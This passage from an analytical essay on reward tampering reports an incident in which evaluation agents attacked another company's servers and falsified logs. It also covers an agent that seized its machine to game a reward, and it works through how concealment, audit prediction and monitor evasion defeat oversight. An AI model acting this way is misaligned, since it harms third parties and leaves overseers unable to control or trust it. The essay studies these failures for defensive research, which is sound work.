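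Most of the agents already had a way to get the answers. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them defeat this check. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the reconstructed flag.

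Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An AI analysis classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence they expected the scorer to read. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands, apparently as small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the independent investigators found altered output in their own transcripts and could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

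Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but no agent alerted anyone.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this.

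OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27, its security staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a message board, but decided not to stop it. After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which erased the board, and resumed testing, but the agents soon created another board. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

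### Broken tasks or trained motives

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents encountered impossible tasks and influenced one another. That description supports the view that better engineering would have prevented it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one the models had solved.

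The isolation was also weak, because the same shared service gave agents a way to communicate and a route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors for written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them knowing what had gone wrong, and the next incident may look different.

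OpenAI also found evidence that training had given the agents an incentive to attack the systems that scored them. Besides the rise in cheating, agents probed beyond the limits of their tasks more often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and this sometimes earned reward. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents also increased sharply.

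Hochberg argues that the conditions behind the July incident are all ordinary. Benchmarks often contain broken tasks, developers want persistent agents, and agents that share infrastructure can find ways to communicate. Import AI (2026) describes a similar, earlier case, in which researchers found that agents had used a German wiki in mid-June to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the June incident.

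Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that only securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra said developers can strengthen the barriers, but agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will look just as hard for holes.

The two explanations are compatible. An agent can learn to look for ways around restrictions in insecure training environments, and a broken task in a weak test environment then gives it a reason and an opportunity to do so. Better engineering could have helped at both stages, but securing only the evaluation would have left the agents' motives unchanged. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

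The agents' motives varied with their circumstances. Different instructions and software made a large difference to their behavior, which should not have happened if training had produced a drive to attack any scorer in any circumstances. Agents also respected some limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

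The evidence about how much training contributed comes from OpenAI alone, because the independent investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. The investigation focused on July 7 to 13 and also excluded whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

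### OpenAI's security response

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk defined in OpenAI's safety policy.

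OpenAI is focusing on making its barriers independent of one another. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run in isolated virtual machines. It is placing one set of network controls around each machine and another around the larger computing cluster. It is also restricting or replacing shared services that could offer a way around these controls, and developing tools that use its own models to attack the defenses regularly.

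OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Its response doesn't rely on containment alone, since it includes the changes to alignment training described earlier.

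### When random audits deter an agent

A developer can't examine every episode closely, but it could examine a few at random and penalize cheating heavily. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies when this would work on an agent that can hide what it did.

A standard result from the economics of law enforcement is that cheating is not worthwhile if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If cheating gains an agent 1 point, the penalty has to be above 10 points when the chance of detection is 10%, and above 100 when the chance is 1%. People's limited wealth puts a practical limit on fines, but a developer who writes an agent's objective can make the penalty as large as they like, so in principle they could audit very rarely.

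Concealment complicates this. Suppose an agent can spend some effort $e$ on hiding a cheat, at a cost of $c(e)$, which leaves a chance $d(e)$ that an audit would find it. If the developer audits a share $a$ of episodes and sets a penalty $F$, a cheat that gains $g$ doesn't pay as long as

$$aF > \max_e \frac{g - c(e)}{d(e)}$$

For example, if an agent gains 1 and spends 0.2 to reduce $d$ to 10%, the right-hand side is 8. If it could spend 0.5 to reduce $d$ to 1%, the right-hand side would be 50. The developer could still deter both cheats with a larger penalty. But if the agent can always erase the evidence for less than it gains, $d$ is zero and no penalty is large enough.

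The agent also must not be able to learn in advance whether the developer will audit it. Suppose finding out reduces its reward by 0.05, and it cheats only when no audit is coming. On average it gains $(1-a) - 0.05$, so the developer must audit at least 95% of episodes to deter cheating, however severe the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore vulnerable to an agent that is good at gathering information.

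More auditing can also make the remaining cheating harder to detect. Some agents stop cheating, but those that continue have more reason to hide it, so the developer may catch a smaller share of the cheating.

Hochberg considers the more common case in which an agent caught cheating only loses the reward. On a task the agent can't solve, this penalty deters concealed cheating only if the chance of detection is above $1 - c - k$, where $k$ is the cost of cheating and $c$ the cost of hiding it, both as fractions of the reward. If these costs add up to 0.2, the monitor has to catch more than 80% of concealed cheats. If they add up to only 0.01 for a more capable agent, it has to catch more than 99%. A monitor that deters one model may therefore fail to deter a more capable one, even if it catches the same share of concealed cheats.

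Repairing the grader avoids this threshold, because even an undetected cheat then earns no reward. But developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal, so the remaining cheats may be the ones the monitors miss.

Gans and Holden apply their analysis to the July incident and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. But the penalty failed because an agent with an impossible task expected to lose at most the credit for that task, which it could not earn honestly anyway. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. The scorer was also fixed in advance, so agents had reason to learn about it.

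The proposed remedies include making evidence harder to erase, making the agent lose more points when it conceals evidence, and giving it credit for stopping. If stopping earns 0.5 points, the net gain from cheating falls from 1 point to 0.5, so at a 10% chance of detection the penalty has to exceed only 5 points. Credit can help even when the developer detects nothing. If the agent loses 0.4 points by erasing the evidence, stopping becomes the better choice once it earns more than 0.6.

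Such a large credit would also tempt agents to give up on tasks they could solve. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study incentives for agents that can hide abilities they have but can't fake abilities they lack. Such an agent could pretend it couldn't solve a task and collect the credit.

A large penalty may also have little effect in training. In the earlier example of four attempts under GRPO, the successful cheat got a weight of about +1.7. If the developer catches it, the weight is about −1.7 whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000. This is because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. With a 1% chance of detection, training would still reinforce the cheat on average. A developer who wants to rely on rare, severe penalties would need an algorithm that preserves their size.

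Penalties that don't change the model may be even less effective. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in an experiment and continued anyway. Its instructions were to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than a reason to stop.

### Which assumptions a more capable agent would break

Objective-level designs are supposed to leave the agent nothing to gain by tampering, so it has no reason to try to get past the barriers protecting its training signal. However, the proofs depend on assumptions, and a more capable agent could make some of those assumptions false.

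Some of these assumptions are more likely to hold as agents become more capable. Belief-based rewards require the agent to know when an observation is fake, and the counterfactual design requires it to predict how the user would have reacted to a different policy. A more capable agent should be better at both. But its beliefs may also be harder for a designer to interpret, which would make a belief-based reward function harder to write.

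Current-reward-function optimization is more vulnerable because its reward function has to be private, and a capable agent is better able to exploit any people or agents that can read it. In the July incident, more than a thousand agents were trying to understand the same scorer and changed their behavior according to what they believed about it, which suggests how such exploitation could happen among agents.

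Decoupled approval is weakest against self-aggrandizing actions, which raise scores only for actions that involve tampering. A skillful agent may find self-aggrandizing actions more often than an agent that damages the scoring system clumsily.

The method also requires the training software to sample the action and the query independently. This should hold however capable the agent is, unless the agent can change the software. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported their test environments. The incident shows why objective-level designs would need their own security, although access to that cluster is not the same as control over the training algorithm.

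MONA prevents an agent from getting credit for later rewards however capable the agent is, but how well the overseer can judge the agent's actions does depend on the agent's capability. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that maximizing an overseer's rating is equivalent to pursuing the overseer's goal only if the rating is an efficient estimate from the agent's point of view, which roughly means that the agent can't predict the rating's errors. This is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. A more capable agent may find more of these errors, and it can also do more in a single step, which gives the overseer more to check.

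In the training task with the impossible update time, MONA might have prevented the agent from learning to take over its machine, because the takeover would have earned credit only if the overseer approved of it. Nobody has tested MONA on agents like these.

All of these designs also assume that the trained model pursues the objective the developer gave it. An error in this assumption is more dangerous when the model is more capable, although capability doesn't itself make the assumption false. The July agents that gave up their own chances in order to help others were not simply maximizing their own scores, so analyzing each agent's score would not have predicted what they did.

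| Protection | What it depends on | How a more capable agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated graders and environments | Barriers without a common flaw | Find rarer flaws and combine them |
| Penalties and audits | Evidence that survives, and audits the agent can't predict | Hide evidence more cheaply, or learn when an audit is coming |
| Training against cheating | Good behavior that carries over to new situations | Reach situations that training didn't cover |
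| Current-reward-function optimization | A private, state-based reward function | Use the function to influence people or other agents |
| Decoupled approval | Corruption that affects all scores equally | Corrupt only the scores that favor tampering |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step | Exploit the overseer's errors, or fit a whole cheat into one step |

A single successful attempt is enough to breach an isolated environment, so the risk grows with both the number of attempts and the agent's skill. An objective-level design that works, or an agent reliably disposed not to tamper, would reduce the number of attempts. If agents tried to get past the barriers a hundred times less often, the ten expected breaches in the earlier example would fall to 0.1, the same improvement as adding a fourth independent barrier. However, developers can test a barrier by attacking it, and it is much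 harder to check that a capable agent would not try to get past one.

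## Cost, neglect and how to divide research effort

A funder outside the AI companies has to ask what its money would add to work that others will do anyway. A rough way to write the value of a grant is

$$V = p_{\text{works}} \times p_{\text{adopted}} \times (1 - p_{\text{anyway}}) \times B$$

where $B$ is the benefit if the method works and developers use it, and $p_{\text{anyway}}$ is the chance that someone would have produced it without the grant. Suppose a tool for securing environments has an 80% chance of working and a 90% chance of adoption, but developers are 90% likely to build something similar themselves. Its value is $0.072B$. A new training objective might have a 20% chance of working, a 30% chance of adoption and a 10% chance of appearing anyway, which gives $0.054B$. With these made-up figures, the tool is twelve times as likely to work and find users, but the grant for it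 is worth only a third more. If the objective became cheap enough to double its chance of adoption, it would be the better grant.

### What developers will pay for themselves

Developers have good commercial reasons to clean their training environments. A coding model that has learned to edit tests will sell badly, and the computing time used to train it that way is wasted. Cheating also inflates scores, so a developer may release the wrong version of a model. Companies already spend heavily on the problem, as Anthropic's month-long rebuild of its environments and OpenAI's monitoring costs show. Public or philanthropic money for cleaning one company's private environments would therefore mostly save that company money.

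But a company has less reason to remove a cheat its customers never notice, or one that mainly harms other people. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers.

Companies may also underinvest in tools that would help all of them. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to build and would save each of ten developers $300,000. No single developer has reason to pay for it, although together they would save $3 million. Companies also have too little reason to publish incident reports, because the publisher is embarrassed and its competitors get most of the lessons. This is the best argument for outside funding of training-signal hygiene, and it is a reason to put open tools, shared reports and independent tests ahead of more work on any one company's graders.

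Independent tests can find important problems. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 before its release, in which an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

Such tests depend on the company's permission, though. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material, but outsiders can't check that material.

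Money alone won't fix this, and some kinds of research outside the AI companies are no longer scarce. Researchers have published at least half a dozen benchmarks that measure cheating by coding agents. Another benchmark would probably add less than a study of how cheating develops during a real training run, but few people outside the companies can observe such a run.

The choice also affects where researchers should work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people at the leading companies to quit. He has a stake in this because he founded a laboratory that wants to grow. Someone who leaves can still work on new objectives or open tools, but gives up the chance to repair the most capable models' training environments. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the company would hire an equally good replacement.

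### Byrnes on designing reward functions

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about making AI safe, argued in late 2025 that hardly anyone works on what a reward function should contain. A reward function is a tiny part of a learning system's code, but it largely determines what the system learns to do. A board-game program that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing learns to win, but if the signs are swapped, the same code learns to lose with equal skill. Yet a typical reinforcement learning textbook spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximizing it. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where most of the relevant research is about how the brain learns from its innate drives and very little about the drives themselves.

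Byrnes expects this to matter because he thinks AI will move away from language models toward agents that learn more like brains do. He points out that a person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while self-driving cars took teams of experts about 15 years and billions of dollars. Brains are also the only known example of general intelligence, and they learn by reinforcement, broadly defined.

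Most reward functions depend only on what an agent visibly does and what happens as a result. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and thinks they will eventually fail with capable agents. A penalty for lying in practice penalizes getting caught, so the agent may learn to lie when nobody will find out. He thinks the argument also applies to language models if reinforcement learning becomes the source of most of their competence.

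Byrnes bases his alternative on human social instincts, which reward people partly for what they think. He illustrates the idea with fear of spiders. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that someone believes is nearby. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by feeding its predictions into the reward, so that believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant too.

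Closing one's eyes to the spider is a kind of sensor tampering, and the brain's supposed solution resembles the belief-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues analyzed. Wu and Tang use a simple version for language models, penalizing internal signs of cheating. With this penalty, as with any reward based on an agent's thoughts, training may change the thoughts instead of the behavior. Byrnes has hypotheses about how human brains handle this kind of problem, but says they need much more experimental evidence.

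Readers raised several objections, one of which was that the driving comparison is unfair because evolution and years of everyday experience prepare people to drive, and a century of redesign has fitted cars and roads to human abilities. Byrnes agreed that the human advantage doesn't come from a better reward function. He thought that even a simple reward function could produce an extremely capable AI, and that the difficulty was producing one that cares about people.

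A more fundamental objection is that any scalar reward may be unsafe to optimize hard. On this view, a capable agent that maximizes one will find extreme solutions its designer didn't want, so the reward function can be only one part of a design that also includes pretraining, constraints on the environment, several separate objectives and tools for reading the model's internal states. Marklund and colleagues' theorems partly support this objection, at least for objectives that score only outcomes and stay fixed.

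Byrnes mainly replies that human drives produce compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. That is some evidence that a suitable reward function exists, but people have limited power and live among others who can stop them. He accepts that the search for such a function may fail and thinks it would be useful to know if none exists.

Another reader suggested searching for good reward functions by simulating many agents learning to cooperate. Byrnes answered that searching a large family of reward functions won't help if every function in it is bad, so theory has to come first. Someone else pointed to existing designs that remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown or fool its monitors. These have been tested only on a small scale, and they work only if the agent maximizes its reward. Turner doubted that training would produce such an agent.

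Byrnes's forecast has become harder to defend since he made it. He cited founding and running a company as something language models couldn't do, and they have since improved very quickly at long tasks. But if developers returned to agents that plan with an explicit reward function, the subject would become urgent with little warning. That is a reason to fund a small group now, even for someone who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong about where AI is heading.

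### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio proposes to avoid the problem by building a system that predicts and has no goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he traces recent misbehavior to the two stages of training. Pretraining teaches models to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. Bengio expects the misbehavior to get worse as models become more capable, unless developers change these training principles.

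Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the alternative, called Scientist AI. Cohen, who made the magic-box argument, is one of the authors. The system works in stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", unless it records a direct measurement or a proof.
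2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given this evidence. To explain why the engineer wrote the sentence, it has to consider whether the bridge is in fact safe, so people can later ask it about the bridge and not only about what engineers tend to write.
3. Ordinary code that people can inspect uses the Predictor's answers. If the Predictor estimates that an action, or even releasing an answer, would raise the risk of harm by more than a set threshold, the code blocks it.

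Training has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after anyone uses its predictions. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It therefore has no reward that it could raise by changing the world, which removes the tampering incentive more thoroughly than changing an agent's reward function does. The Predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause.

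The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Predictors that fit the data equally well form a group. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

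Everything depends on those two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues argue are small but don't measure. They reason that a serious, planned harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. Few Predictors would do so by chance, and training doesn't reward it. This is plausible for planned deception, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or hostile questions designed to mislead the Predictor. The whole design also depends on a method for rewriting the data, which they haven't finished.

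The gap about hostile questions matters most for reward tampering. If a company uses the Predictor to screen an ordinary agent's actions, that agent still gains from tampering and may search for actions whose danger the Predictor misses. The guarantee covers the Predictor's motives but gives little assurance that the Predictor can withstand an agent trying to get past it.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal to build Scientist AI. At its launch in June 2025 it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By February 2026 it had a letter of intent from the Canadian government and wanted to grow to more than 200 staff, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had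 donated computing resources for training core parts of the system at scale, and in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

LawZero has no finished product yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a favorable opinion piece, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that Scientist AI will begin as a guardrail on other companies' models. Scientist AI was neglected in early 2025, but an extra grant to LawZero would now do much less to reduce neglect than the same grant to a small group working on, say, decoupled approval for language models.

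Some of this research may also help with current systems. LawZero reports that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence they were reading when researchers disturbed their internal activity. Developers who suppress a model's internal signals of being tested, to see how it behaves without them, should therefore check whether the model detects the intervention.

### How fast progress affects the choice

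METR measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks models can complete. On its original plot, that time doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the plot with longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. At the original rate, task length would grow eightfold in a year and about five hundredfold in the three years a doctoral project might take. The three-year extrapolation is unreliable, and task length doesn't measure an agent's ability to break out of an isolated environment. But a method designed for today's agents may face very different ones within a year.

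Progress may also speed up further. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

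If developers will soon train much more capable models, methods they can use in the next training run become more valuable. A secure grader can protect that run, but a design that needs five more years of theory would not be ready in time. The next models will also do much of the later research, including safety research, and a model that has learned to satisfy graders might produce safety results that look convincing but are wrong. People would find such errors hardest to catch in work that no program can check. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

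The same figures are also a reason to start preparing for agents too capable for present defenses. If isolation would have worked for ten years at the old pace but will work for only two at the new one, researchers have lost eight years to find a replacement. They can't count on finishing that work quickly once isolation fails, because the agents they would have to retrain may already be hard to control.

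AI might shorten the preparation by helping to extend the proofs of Everitt and colleagues to agents that learn before deployment, since models are very good at mathematics that a computer can check. Deciding which assumptions describe a real training system takes judgment, and METR found models weaker at tasks that require it. Researchers working on objective-level designs may therefore do best to focus on the assumptions and leave more of the proofs to models.

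Both lines of reasoning favor projects that give results soon. Training a coding agent with MONA in environments with known weaknesses would take months and would show how much capability developers lose by using it. If the loss were small, they could use MONA in the next run. If it were large, researchers would know what they had to improve before isolation became unreliable. For comparison, OpenAI's monitoring bill shows that at least one developer will pay about 20% more for safety after a serious incident.

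### Using methods together

A detector works better when the agent's objective doesn't reward tampering that the detector misses. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for tampering that goes undetected and loses 1 point for tampering that is caught. If the detector catches 90% of cases, tampering loses the agent 0.8 points on average. If the agent learns to evade the detector so that it catches only 10%, tampering gains 0.8 points on average and training reinforces the evasion.

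If the objective removes the gain from undetected tampering, the averages become −0.9 and −0.1. Evading detection still reduces the agent's losses, but tampering never gives it a better result than leaving the reward process alone, so even a poor detector helps. With decoupled approval, this would hold only if the agent couldn't corrupt scores in a way that favored tampering.

MONA and a separate grading environment also address different failures. The separate environment stops an agent from editing the tests in a single step, which MONA may not prevent. MONA removes the reward for a longer plan to reach that environment.

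*AI Safety*, a paper from September 2026, argues that Scientist AI needs similar support and gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates what the patch might do, while separate verification and operational controls limit the damage if the estimate is wrong. This works only if the protections use different evidence. If the Predictor and the verification software both rely on a log that the agent can edit, one false entry could defeat both.

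### Beliefs and priorities

The table below applies to researchers and funders outside AI companies. It assumes developers keep paying to secure their own environments. "Price" includes lost capability, extra computing and human feedback.

| Do trained models come to seek reward? | How long will isolation hold? | Price of new objectives | Where outside effort should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Many years | High | Nearly all to open tools, independent tests and training against cheating |
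| Rarely | A few years | Low | About half to training against cheating, half to trials of MONA and decoupled approval, which also stop training from reinforcing accidental tampering |
| Often | Many years | High | Mostly to independent attacks on graders, with a small group working to lower the price |
| Often | A few years | Low | Mostly to trials of new objectives in realistic training runs |
| Often | A few years | High | Split between lowering the price, alternative designs such as Scientist AI, and better containment to gain time |
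| Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | Mostly to short experiments that measure reward-seeking, test isolation against stronger agents and establish the price |
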